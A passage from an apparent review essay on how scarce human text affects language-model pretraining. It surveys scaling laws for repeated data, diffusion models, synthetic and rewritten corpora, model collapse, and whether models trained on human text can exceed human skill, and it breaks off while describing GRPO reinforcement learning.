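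With ordinary weight decay, P is about 0.023. If a developer trains on 20 tokens per parameter, counting repeats, then with four passes N/U is 0.2 and the penalty is 0.023 × 3 × 0.2, or 0.014 nats. With 16 passes, N/U is 0.8 and the penalty is 0.28 nats, twenty times as large. This helps explain why four passes seem to do almost no harm while many more passes do. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70%.

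A more flexible version of the formula, in which the penalty grows faster than the number of repeats, fits better. It implies that beyond a certain compute budget, a developer should make fewer passes over the data and train a larger model. Lovelace and colleagues tested this by training models with the size and number of passes that were optimal under each formula, given 500 million tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Under the Chinchilla law, this meant 700 million parameters and 10 passes, and the loss was 3.02 nats. Under Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, it meant 950 million parameters and 7 passes, and the loss was 2.96. Under the new formula, it meant 2.2 billion parameters and 3 passes, and the loss was 2.88.

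Lovelace and colleagues also explained why the older advice differed. Muennighoff and colleagues had taken their basic constants from DeepMind's experiments, and these explained only 71% of the variation among their own single-pass runs, while constants fitted to those runs explained 99%. With the better constants, surplus parameters no longer lost value at a noticeable rate, and the best choice under the old formula also became a larger model trained for fewer passes. That makes the original advice hard to defend, although the finding about four passes does not depend on that advice.

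Lovelace and colleagues' results are the main support for Nesov's rule of splitting a shortfall of text equally between repetition and model size. Their fitted constants give the ideal size and amount of text for each budget, which allows a comparison with what their formula recommends at ordinary weight decay:

| Unique tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Shortfall | Equal split | Recommended model, relative to ideal | Recommended passes |
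|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 8× | 2.8 each | 1.7× | 5 |
| 500 million | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 10× | 3.2 each | 3.5× | 3 |
| 250 million | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 12× | 3.4 each | 2.5× | 5 |
| 500 million | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 12× | 3.5 each | 6× | 2 |
| 250 million | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 16× | 4.0 each | 7× | 2 |

An equal split is close to the recommendation in the second row and a rough average of the others, but the experiments didn't establish it as a rule. Strong weight decay moves the recommendation back towards repetition. For the last row, it favours training 1 billion parameters for 6 passes rather than 3 billion for 2, and lowers the loss from 3.14 to 3.01 nats. The choice of split may not matter much for the 4.5-fold shortfall that Nesov projects for 2028, since by Muennighoff and colleagues' formula 4.5 passes are worth 92% as much as the same amount of new text.

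Another paper from May 2026, *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026), recommends smaller models and more passes as text gets more expensive. This advice seems contrary because the paper fixes a budget of money, not an amount of text, so a developer can save by buying less text. In its example, a developer paying web prices buys 120 billion tokens and makes 2.7 passes with a 4.4-billion-parameter model. A developer paying for expert-made data buys 0.86 billion tokens and makes 1,250 passes with a 210-million-parameter model. Bryant and Liu chose the example's overfitting constants for illustration, so the numbers are not a forecast.

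Bryant and Liu disagree with Lovelace and colleagues about the effect of additional passes. Bryant and Liu's formula has separate terms for a model that is too small, one that has trained too little and one that overfits. The overfitting term depends on model size and the amount of unique text, but not on the number of passes. This implies that there is a best model size for a fixed text, and that any further compute should go to more passes. The disagreement may come partly from how they measure loss. Bryant and Liu take the lowest value at any point in training, which additional passes cannot raise, while Lovelace and colleagues take the final value. Bryant and Liu's own language models were tiny, but they also fitted their formula to five published collections of larger runs. In each collection, it predicted the runs that used the most compute better than any of the five older formulas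 they compared.

### When extra compute stops helping

In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (July 2026) asked how much a developer could gain from repeating text before it stopped helping. They trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion unique tokens. Their formula has the same shape as Muennighoff and colleagues', but R\*, the most that repetition can add, was a constant in the earlier formula and now falls as the model grows and as the number of unique tokens per parameter grows.

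Training runs can be divided into three regimes. A run is compute-bound if more passes over the same text would still lower the loss. It is data-bound if more passes no longer help and only new text would. It is model-bound if even unlimited new text would not help and only a larger model would. The compute-bound region narrows as models grow.

At 20 unique tokens per parameter, their rounded constants give these limits:

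| Parameters | Most that repetition can add, as a multiple of the unique text |
|---|---|
| 30 million | 14 |
| 600 million | 4 |
| 3 billion (extrapolated) | 2 |
| 70 billion (extrapolated) | 0.6 |

The figure for the smallest model is close to the 15.4 that Muennighoff and colleagues found. But for 70 billion parameters, endless repetition of 1.4 trillion tokens would be worth no more than 0.8 trillion new ones. Qin and colleagues recommend fewer passes as models and datasets grow, and they extrapolate that four passes is right only for models of around 3 billion parameters. They found that rewriting the text instead of repeating it worked better for small models and worse for large ones.

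If this extrapolation is right, it is also evidence against an equal split. A developer training a very large model would gain little after the first repeat and should use the remaining compute to make the model larger, until it also becomes too large for the amount of text.

### Diffusion language models

Most language models predict text from left to right, so each pass over a sentence trains them to predict the same tokens from the same preceding text. A masked diffusion model instead learns to fill in tokens hidden at random. The hidden tokens change with each pass, so repeating a sentence gives the model new prediction problems.

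Two papers found that this makes diffusion models better at learning from repeated text. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, showed that diffusion models overtake ordinary models once there is enough compute for many passes over the text. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, trained a diffusion model with 1.7 billion parameters on 10 billion unique tokens of Python code, with enough compute for about 150 passes. It overtook an ordinary model trained under matched settings. Another of their diffusion models, with 1 billion parameters and trained on only 1 billion unique tokens, scored over 33% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%.

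Later work suggests that the ordinary models in these comparisons were badly regularised. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of the diffusion models' advantage to randomly hiding tokens, and reports that ordinary models do as well or better with enough regularisation. Ni and colleagues had tried adding noise to the ordinary model's inputs and parameters, which helped but did not close the gap.

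In June 2026, Xu, Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, using models of 140 million to 664 million parameters and 100 million unique tokens. At the usual weight decay of 0.1, a diffusion model with 257 million parameters reached a loss of 3.60 nats, compared with 3.88 for an ordinary model. With much stronger weight decay, the diffusion model reached 3.48 and the ordinary one 3.42. The second difference means little, because the loss reported for a diffusion model is an upper bound on its true loss. Most of the original gap at this scale therefore came from the weight decay setting. Nobody has shown the same for Ni and colleagues' larger code model.

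Hiding tokens still helps a little. Xu and colleagues trained ordinary models with strong weight decay on two versions of each text, one intact and one with some of the input hidden. For models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and 200 to 400 million unique tokens, they estimate that this was worth about 1.3 times as much text. They assume unlimited compute, so they do not say how to divide a compute budget between model size and passes over the text. They also found that extra unique text helped large models more than small ones, which the additive Chinchilla formula cannot represent. A formula that couples size and data predicted the losses at 400 million tokens about five times as accurately as the additive one.

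### Repeating only part of the text

All these experiments repeat a whole dataset evenly, but real training sets contain some passages many more times than others, partly because filters miss duplicates. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML) measured how much this uneven repetition harms a model. In the paper's runs, 90% of the training tokens were new. The other 10% came from repeating a smaller pool of documents, whose size the researchers varied.

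Repetition did the most damage when the repeated pool was of middling size. In the worst case for a model of 344 million parameters, the pool held about 4.5 million tokens and the model saw it about 155 times. The loss rose by only a few per cent, but the model was no better than one trained without repetition on 67% of the compute. The repeated text took up only a tenth of the training, so leaving it out and stopping early would have produced a better model.

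A model can memorise a very small pool of text with little harm to its performance, and a large pool repeated a few times is almost as good as new text. Between these extremes, fitting the repeated documents seems to reduce the model's ability to generalise considerably. Chudnovsky and colleagues found the same pattern in a simple linear regression with duplicated data, so it is not limited to language models.

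The most harmful number of repeats fell almost in inverse proportion to model size, from about 1,400 at 34 million parameters to 155 at 344 million. Extending that trend gives about 18 repeats at 3 billion parameters and fewer than one at 70 billion, which is impossible, so the trend must change somewhere. Still, it suggests that duplicates harm large models at repeat counts that small ones tolerate. Developers who show a model their best sources many times and the rest of the corpus once are taking a risk that the evidence on repeating the whole corpus evenly four times does not cover.

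### From small runs to the largest ones

The largest run in these studies of scarce data used about 10²² FLOP. Nesov's estimate for the largest training run of 2026 is more than 100,000 times that. Most of the newer formulas also come from models with at most 1.4 billion parameters.

Muennighoff and colleagues' 8.7-billion-parameter model provides a modest test of whether small runs predict larger ones. Training it on four passes over the same text raised its loss by 0.5%, or about 0.011 nats. Lovelace and colleagues' simplest formula, with constants from models up to a billion parameters, predicts a rise of 0.014. Their more flexible formula predicts 0.038 and Qin and colleagues' formula about 0.04, so the two formulas with more freedom to fit the small runs overstate the harm more than threefold. However, the text and training settings were different, and this matters a great deal. When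 Lovelace and colleagues fitted the simple formula to the older runs, P was an eighth of its value for their own runs.

Kim and colleagues' expectation that their saving will persist is no safer. They repeated their experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a curve for each method to show how its best loss changes as the amount of text grows. The curves had nearly the same exponent and nearly the same floor, between 1.89 and 1.96 nats, which would make the saving a constant factor at any scale. But Xu and colleagues' formula, which also fits Kim and colleagues' data better than the Chinchilla form does, puts the floor for Xu's team's own models at only 0.31 nats, even though both teams drew on the same collection of web text. Experiments with 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens evidently cannot settle where the curves level off, and DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are about 20,000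 times the top of that range.

The formulas also give different results for models like those developers now train. If one treats DeepSeek-V4-Pro as a dense model with only its 49 billion active parameters, Lovelace and colleagues' simple formula puts the penalty for four passes at 0.0001 nats, so repeated text would be practically as good as new text. Qin and colleagues' formula implies that any number of repeats would be worth at most 15% more new text. Repeating all the text equally a few times is probably safe for such a model, since neither formula predicts much harm, but no one will know whether it adds anything until someone runs the comparison at that scale.

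## What selecting, rewriting and generating text can add

Developers can change the training data instead of training again on the same pages. They filter web pages more strictly, and they use models to rewrite the pages they keep and to generate new text.

### Choosing better text

Patel and Han measured how much of the recent progress in pretraining came from better text. They took a published model recipe and a public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models using combinations of recipe and corpus, with compute budgets of 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The oldest corpus, OpenWebText, holds about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on crawls of the whole web and keeps the pages that a classifier predicts will improve a model. Losses on different corpora are not comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly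 easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

At the largest budget, replacing the oldest corpus with the newest gave the 12-fold saving in compute mentioned earlier. Replacing GPT-2's recipe with that of OLMo 2, an open model from 2025, gave the 3.7-fold saving. Changing both together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, which is less than the 44-fold gain from multiplying the two savings.

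Patel and Han warn against concluding that model design hardly matters. They argue that its main contribution was to keep very large training runs from breaking down, which cannot be seen in small runs. They also expect clean text to help small models most, because small models have little capacity to store useless text. Most of the corpora are selected from the same web crawls, so better filtering makes better use of a fixed stock of text without adding to it.

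Only a small part of that stock is high quality. *K2-Horizon* graded 6.75 trillion tokens of web text with three classifiers and put 0.98 trillion in the top tier. To train on 33 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek did, a developer using only that tier would have to go through it about 34 times.

Small experiments can also lead researchers to choose the wrong text for a large model. The same team compared a training mixture heavy in web pages with one heavy in questions, instructions and answers. At 1.5 billion parameters, the web-heavy mixture averaged 36.6 on 13 tests and the other averaged 40.5. Scaling laws fitted to small runs predicted the opposite order at 31 billion parameters, with 57.4 for the web-heavy mixture and 55.1 for the other. The team used only the web-heavy mixture at full size, so nobody has confirmed the reversal. The prediction is consistent with Patel and Han's warning that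 gains from selection may shrink as models grow.

### Rewriting a page

To rewrite text, a developer gives a language model an existing page and an instruction, such as to turn the page into a list of questions and answers. The developer then removes broken or unfinished outputs, mixes the rest with original pages, and trains a new model on the mixture.

Rewriting a text keeps the facts the same but makes the new model predict different words from a different context, so memorising one wording no longer helps. In the lecture *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, Nvidia researcher Tramel (2026) uses a sentence about California, which generated about 285 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2019, nearly a fifth of it from solar power. One rewrite could be a question about the share that came from solar. Another could be a question about the amount, answered with the calculation 285 × 0.2 = 57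 terawatt-hours. According to Tramel, the Kimi K2 team found that training once on each of ten rewrites worked at least as well as training ten times on one rewrite.

The kind of rewriting matters a great deal. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens, half of them original web pages and half rewritten by a model with a billion parameters. The average scores on 12 tests were:

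| Rewritten half | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mathematical word problems | 15.31 |
| Tables, each with a question | 14.83 |
| Varied questions and answers | 14.58 |
| Tutorials | 14.30 |
| Condensed version | 13.17 |
| Paraphrase in the style of Wikipedia | 13.14 |
| Passages of extracted facts | 11.81 |

Even plain paraphrasing improved on its source, a web collection that scored only 11.82 unaltered. It looks useless when compared with DCLM, the best unaltered web collection tested, which scored 13.77. That comparison is a little unfair, because the paraphrased pages came from a different collection.

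Some of the gain may come from making training text look like the tests. Training on tables raised the score on SQuAD, which tests answering questions about a passage, by 18.7 points over DCLM. But it lowered the score on HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, from 9.25 to 7.66.

Using a larger model to rewrite the text brought no clear benefit. With a rewriter of 27 billion parameters instead of one billion, the score for word problems was 14.76. The difference from the smaller rewriter's score is not much larger than the variation between repeated runs. Rewriting rearranges what is already in the text, and a small model can do that well enough.

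Rewriting can also make use of pages that a filter would throw out. When Niklaus and colleagues replaced half of their good web text with tutorials based on low-quality pages, the score rose from 11.82 to 12.99. Tutorials based on good pages did better still, but a developer who has run out of good pages could use low-quality ones this way.

### What rewriting costs

Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter of the rewriter, so the total compute is

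C = 6 × N × D + 2 × N_rewriter × D_rewritten

Nvidia's Nemotron-CC corpus contains 6.3 trillion tokens, 1.9 trillion of them rewritten by a model with 12 billion parameters. By this formula, the rewriting took 4.6 × 10²² FLOP, about 15% of the compute needed to train an 8-billion-parameter model on the whole corpus.

Rewriting text can save much more compute than it uses. BeyondWeb is a project that rewrites web pages in several styles. According to Tramel, an 8-billion-parameter model needed 23.2 billion BeyondWeb tokens to match the accuracy it reached with 180 billion tokens from RedPajama, an open text collection. The total compute, including the rewriting, was about a seventh as much.

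Tramel estimates a cost of $14 to $35 per billion tokens on 2024 hardware, or at most $35,000 per trillion, compared with about $80 million for a trillion tokens of used books.

At these prices, variety is harder to get than volume. Niklaus and colleagues asked models of similar size to write 10,000 math word problems each. Alibaba's Qwen 3 began 7,619 of its problems with the same word, "Problem:", while Hugging Face's SmolLM2 produced 1,897 different openings. In a smaller sample, 68% of SmolLM2's outputs contained a complete solution, compared with all of Qwen's. Yet models trained on SmolLM2's text scored higher, averaging 16.55 across four formats, compared with 14.49 for those trained on Qwen's. Variety may not be the only reason, since SmolLM2's training had included rewriting tasks.

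### How much rewritten text to mix in

In most experiments, a mixture of human and machine-written text worked best, but the best proportions varied. Niklaus and colleagues got their best scores with 60% to 80% synthetic text. Tramel cites Kang and colleagues' study of more than 1,000 models, in which a mix of one third rewritten text and two thirds web text worked best and sped up training five to ten times. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports an optimum of about 12.5% synthetic text for a model with 3 billion parameters and 25% for one with 6 billion, both trained on around a trillion tokens. For the larger model, 25% was the highest share tested, so the optimum could be higher.

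The best share limits how far a developer can stretch a fixed amount of human text. If a share s of the training set is synthetic, each human token supports 1/(1 − s) tokens in total. At the growth rates in the forecast by Villalobos and colleagues, each share would put off the date when text runs out by this much:

| Experiment | Best synthetic share | Training set, as a multiple of the human text | Delay |
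|---|---|---|---|
| *Continually self-improving AI*, 3 billion parameters | 12.5% | 1.14 | 2 months |
| *Continually self-improving AI*, 6 billion parameters | 25% | 1.33 | 4 months |
| Kang and colleagues | 33% | 1.5 | 6 months |
| Niklaus and colleagues | 60–80% | 2.5–5 | 14 months to 2 years |

The delays could be longer in practice, because Niklaus and colleagues had plenty of fresh web text to use instead of synthetic text. A developer whose only alternative is to train on the same pages a tenth time should accept a larger share of synthetic text.

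A direct comparison suggests that, in some settings, training on rewritten text works about as well as training on the same amount of new human-written text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes further training of an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of real web pages, questions and answers made from the same pages, or both. The average scores were 0.440, 0.441 and 0.439, respectively. Real pages gave slightly better results on knowledge and mathematics.

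The order in which a model trains on synthetic and real text may also matter. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) found that mixing in synthetic text throughout training left a lasting error, and that using the synthetic text first and the real text afterwards reduced it. The paper's language experiments used small models and at most 200 million synthetic tokens. They also showed that text from a poor generator can make the final model worse.

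### Writing text from scratch

Models can also write textbooks, exercises and solutions that no web page contains. Microsoft's Phi models made this approach well known. According to Tramel, Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters and was trained on about 40% synthetic text, beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on tests of graduate-level science and competition mathematics. But somebody has to list everything a model ought to know, and that list can never be complete. Cosmopedia, an open attempt to copy the approach, reached 25 billion tokens and scored 10.33 in tests by Niklaus and colleagues, well below the score for ordinary web text.

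*It's All Training* (2026) presents SYNTH, a fully synthetic corpus that started from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. A 600-million-parameter model trained on it could follow instructions and reason without any further training. The same model trained on web data gave no valid answers until it had been trained to respond to instructions, and even then it trailed by more than ten points. Yet an earlier release of SYNTH scored only 10.03 in tests by Niklaus and colleagues. Both results can be right, because those tests measure how well a briefly trained model picks the right continuation, while training on SYNTH teaches a model to answer questions.

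The largest open example is K2-Horizon, with about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. To get enough variety, the team had a model write each programming task from a randomly chosen algorithm, a piece of real code and a set of options such as difficulty, subject and style. The algorithms and options alone allow 66 billion combinations, and the team generated 259 million tasks. The team also took about 6 million questions, looked up eight relevant web documents for each, and had a model write about them in formats such as a legal memorandum or a plan with risks and deadlines. This produced 1.1 billion texts, about 180 per question. Because repetitive text compresses better, the team compressed samples of the output to check for repetitive patterns and found that the final versions were nearly as varied as natural text.

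Random choices do not guarantee useful variety. More than 80% of K2-Horizon's mathematics problems came from computer-generated templates. Only 4% were about prime numbers or factors, but these produced 59% to 70% of the solutions that were too long to use.

The team did not check most of the answers, reasoning that a solution with a wrong result still contains thousands of correct steps, and that strict checking would discard those steps and reduce variety. But the solutions came from finished models by OpenAI and Alibaba, which had themselves learned from a great deal of text. K2-Horizon's results are good evidence that a developer can use synthetic text to catch up. They provide less evidence about a developer whose own model is already the best, since it has no better one to learn from.

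Some researchers have trained models on data without language, such as nested brackets and the patterns of cellular automata, as a warm-up before ordinary pretraining. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, But Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) reports that this saved at least 21 billion tokens of later training for a 3-billion-parameter model. But *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) reports that with only 100 million tokens of human text and a fixed compute budget, repeating the text worked better than every warm-up tried.

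### The data processing inequality

Information theory seems to rule out any gain from synthetic text. Let W be the facts about the world, X the text that people wrote about them, and Y anything that a model writes from X. The data processing inequality states that

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

where I, the mutual information, is the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. No processing of X can tell a reader more about W than X already does. If the model that writes Y has learned from other text too, or receives facts in its prompt, X must include those sources. Random choices make its outputs more varied but carry no information about W.

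For example, suppose it rains on half of all days, and a diary records the weather correctly nine days in ten. Each entry gives 0.53 bits of information about whether it rained. If a copyist then gets one entry in ten wrong, the copy is right on 82% of days and each entry gives 0.32 bits. A copy of that copy, made with the same error rate, gives 0.20 bits per entry.

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply this to a model that trains on its own output. Without outside information, each new version has at most as much information about its task as the last one. They describe a model that judged whether answers followed a user's wishes, which it had to guess. Each time they retrained it on its own verdicts, it became stricter, until it rejected nearly everything, although the answers had not changed.

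The inequality is correct, but it leaves three ways for synthetic text to help. First, it compares the new text with the old text, not with what a model has learned from the old text. A model learns only a small part of the information in the pages it trains on, so it can learn more from a clearer version of a page even if that version contains no more information. This is probably why training on text rewritten by a small model can improve a much larger one.

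Computation can also make information easier to learn. Finzi and colleagues point out that the inequality assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. A real model cannot factor a very large number, for example, but a developer can easily choose two primes, multiply them, and give the model the product followed by its factors. Finzi and colleagues therefore advise generating data with processes that are hard to run in reverse.

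*K2-Horizon* includes a simpler example, which its team calls decompressing the web. An ordinary program adds questions to good web pages, such as how often the letter *g* occurs or which people the page mentions most, and computes the answers. A careful reader could work out every answer from the page, but the page doesn't include the steps.

Finally, new information can come in from outside. If S is an outside signal and Z is what the model knows after training on text D, the limit becomes

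I(W; Z) ≤ I(W; D) + I(W; S | D)

where the last term is what S reveals about the world beyond D. In the rain example, a second, independent diary that is also right nine days in ten raises the total from 0.53 to 0.74 bits per day.

Li and colleagues count proof checkers and software tests among these outside signals, alongside real environments. Their formula does not really explain why proof checkers help. Whether a proof is valid follows from the rules of logic, so once the training text includes those rules, a verdict adds no information in Shannon's sense. The verdict saves the model a computation that it might get wrong. A laboratory measurement or a customer's reply does add information, because reasoning from existing text could not have supplied it. Rewriting and checking can therefore add a lot to mathematics and programming, but a person or an instrument still has to observe facts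 that nobody has recorded.

### Model collapse

In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported in Nature that models deteriorate when each is trained on the output of the one before, an effect researchers call model collapse. The models first lose information about rare cases, and later their outputs become more alike.

Rare cases can disappear from generated text because of sampling. If a fact appears in one text out of a thousand, and a model generates a thousand texts at the same frequency, the probability that none of them contains the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case, a model trained only on those texts cannot learn the fact.

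A bell curve shows the whole process. Suppose one measures 100 people's heights, fits a bell curve to them, draws 100 new heights from the curve, fits another curve to those, and so on. The average of each sample lies slightly closer to the sample's own points than the true average does, so the fitted variance, the average squared distance from the mean, comes out slightly too small. With n points per sample, the expected variance after t fits is

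σ² × (1 − 1/n)^t

where σ² is the true variance. The mean also wanders a little at each step. In the end, the curve shrinks to a single height, typically about one original standard deviation from the true mean. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) uses the same kind of example to illustrate how diversity disappears.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers do not throw away old data. If one keeps the original heights and all the generated ones, and fits each new curve to everything so far, the new points have less and less influence. The kth fit then reduces the expected variance by only a factor of 1 − 1/(nk²). Because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to only 1.64, the total loss has a limit. With 100 points per round, the expected variance as a share of the true one is:

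| Number of fits | Only the newest points | All points kept | Real points among all those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| 10 | 90% | 98.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 37% | 98.4% | 1% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 98.4% | 0.2% |

Keeping all earlier data, both real and synthetic, prevents model collapse even though real data becomes a tiny share of the total. This is much closer to what developers do, because they still have the human text they collected earlier and most of their synthetic text starts from human pages. The danger is greater for new subjects, where machine-written pages may outnumber human ones from the start. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* describes an upper limit on the safe share of synthetic data, and this limit varies by task.

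Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) later showed in *Lost in Retraining* that adding a single real data point in each round of retraining can prevent collapse, however many generated points the round contains. Physical Review Letters published a version of the work in May 2026. The proof covers exponential families, a class of fairly simple statistical models. Jangjoo and colleagues worked through three examples: a set of magnets that each point up or down, a list of separate categories, and counts that follow a Poisson distribution, such as the number of calls to an office in an hour. They demonstrated that the real data point prevented collapse for the magnets and the counts. In some cases, a penalty on extreme parameter values also prevented collapse without any real data.

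A model can avoid collapse and still be inaccurate. Suppose an office gets ten calls an hour on average, and each round adds one newly observed hour to a very large number of generated ones. By the paper's formula, the fitted average settles around 10 but keeps varying, with a standard deviation of √(10/2), or about 2.2 calls. Hundreds of rounds of real observations therefore give an estimate no more accurate than the average of two observed hours. The paper doesn't cover the bell curve, but the same calculation gives an average variance of two thirds of the true one, where pure self-training would give zero.

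Jangjoo and colleagues caution that their proof relies on classical statistics, which assumes far fewer parameters than large neural networks have. Roudi told Live Science that larger models are the next step, and the outlet noted that no deployed system has yet collapsed. Even if the result carries over to larger models, one human document per round would only keep a model's output from becoming uniform. A developer would still need the documents that record rare facts to keep the model accurate about them.

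## Whether a model that learns from people stops at human skill

AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* rejects an argument that it calls common and that long confused its writer. The argument is that pretraining teaches a model to write what people would write, however much text a developer collects, rewrites or generates. For example, a perfect predictor that continues a chess game between two beginners would play like a beginner, blunders included. On this view, more text would make the imitation more accurate but no more skilled.

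Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove a version of the argument. Suppose that k experts write the training text, and that expert i gives answer y to question x with probability f_i(y|x). If every expert is equally likely to have written any given answer, the model with the lowest possible loss predicts the average of the experts:

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ f_i(y|x)

The model's expected score is then the average of the experts' scores, so it can't exceed the best expert's score. A model trained on answers from three experts who are right 90%, 70% and 50% of the time would be right 70% of the time. This ceiling is lower than the informal argument suggests, because the model matches the experts' average score rather than the best expert's.

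The proof assumes that all the experts write equally often about every question, which is often untrue of real text. It also assumes that the model gives each answer exactly as often as the experts do, which developers can easily change.

### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

A writer often knows something that the earlier text doesn't reveal. A chemist who reports that a new compound melted at 164°C has read the number off an instrument, but a model can predict it only by working it out from the compound's structure. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this point in 2023 in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. His examples include the results sections of scientific papers and lists in which a large number comes before its prime factors.

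Pretraining therefore keeps rewarding better predictions after a model has passed human level, but the model won't necessarily write better than people. If a text seems to be by a careless student, the best prediction for the next line may be a mistake, even when the model could solve the problem. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress who plays an error-prone character but isn't like that herself. Someone still has to get the model to use its own ability instead of imitating a less able writer.

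Yudkowsky also claimed that the training task is harder than being a human, and several commenters disputed this. People face many tasks that nobody performs perfectly, so the claim seems to compare perfect prediction with ordinary human performance at everything else. The commenters did not refute his narrower claim that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement past human level. That removes one reason to expect a ceiling, but we can't infer from it how far a real model will get. For example, melting points make up very little of the web, so a model may lower its loss more easily by learning which surnames are common.

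### People against models at next-token prediction

In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues had sixty people play a modern version of Shannon's guessing game, guessing each next token in passages from web pages before seeing it. The players made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020. Even a model with 125 million parameters beat every player. Practice didn't seem to help much, since the seven people who each made more than 500 guesses, over roughly five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

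Part of the gap may come from tokens that are only pieces of words, which people aren't used to guessing. Counting only whole words shrank the gap considerably.

A second experiment measured how well people judge probabilities. Nobody can assign a probability to each of 50,000 tokens, so 54 participants saw the true next token beside one generated by a small model and estimated how likely each was to be the true one. A probability can be calculated from such comparisons. If a person thinks that one alternative is half as likely as the true token, another is a quarter as likely, and nothing else is possible, the true token's probability is 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or 57%. By this measure, people did worse than the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. The first experiment is better evidence, however, because some participants in the second found the scoring confusing and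 people are generally bad at giving well-calibrated probabilities.

These results show that models can become better than people at prediction. That doesn't necessarily make them better at other skills, since GPT-2 wrote much less coherently than people do. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may predict better partly because they store more general knowledge than people, and could still be poor at planning.

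### Pooling what many people know

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, studied how a model can know more than any of its sources. They made up facts about fictional people and places, and simulated experts who each believed some of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. They trained GPT-2 on paragraphs generated from those beliefs. In one experiment, each expert was right about only 20% of the facts. With 100 experts, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly.

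This works because the experts make different mistakes. On a typical question, about 20 of the 100 experts give the right answer and the other 80 scatter over many wrong ones, so the right answer is the most common. The model also has to choose its most likely answer, which developers control with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each answer with the probability it assigns to that answer, and its accuracy stayed close to the experts' 20%. At a temperature near 0, it almost always gives the most likely answer, which is like taking a vote among the experts.

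A vote fails when people share a misconception. If 30 of the 100 experts believed the same falsehood, it would beat the 20 correct answers. The model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know. For two experts, a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that the model can beat both only if

E[(r_a(x) − r_b(x)) × (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

Here r_a(x) is how well expert a does on question x, and g(a|x) is the probability that a text about x comes from a. The condition requires that experts who do better on a question also tend to write more about it, as lawyers do about law.

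A model may also combine facts from different authors, even if no single author knew all of them. If one author writes where a singer was born and another writes which river runs through that town, a model that has learned both facts could name the river in the singer's birthplace.

### A chess model that beats its teachers

Zhang and colleagues tested voting with games played by real people. They took about a billion games from the chess website Lichess and trained models with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in the written record of each game. They gave the models no board or rules. Each model trained only on games by players below a certain rating, and the team then worked out the model's own rating from 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

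At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 played at about 1500. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 1500 should score more than 90% against one rated 1000. At a temperature of 1, neither model had this advantage over the players it learned from. Most of the improvement came from a few positions in each game where weak players often blunder, but in different ways. Lowering the temperature raised the model's chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points in an average position, but by more than 5 points in some.

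The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that random mistakes don't explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. Consistent with this, the stronger players' moves were less varied in common positions. Those players probably lack knowledge that a vote can't supply, because almost none of them have it. The paper states that removing errors gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

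The combined knowledge of many people still sets a much higher limit than the skill of any one of them. A model that had every specialist's knowledge and avoided careless mistakes would outperform each specialist at most work that crosses fields. To improve further, it would need a way to identify good answers besides agreement among authors.

### Search plus a check

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program determines which of the model's attempts to reinforce. It may compare the model's final answer with the known one, or run the model's code on a set of tests. No person has to show the model how to solve the problem.

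Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, set out the calculation in GRPO, a widely used version of the method. Each attempt gets a reward r_i of 1 or 0, and the size of the update depends on

A_i = (r_i − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

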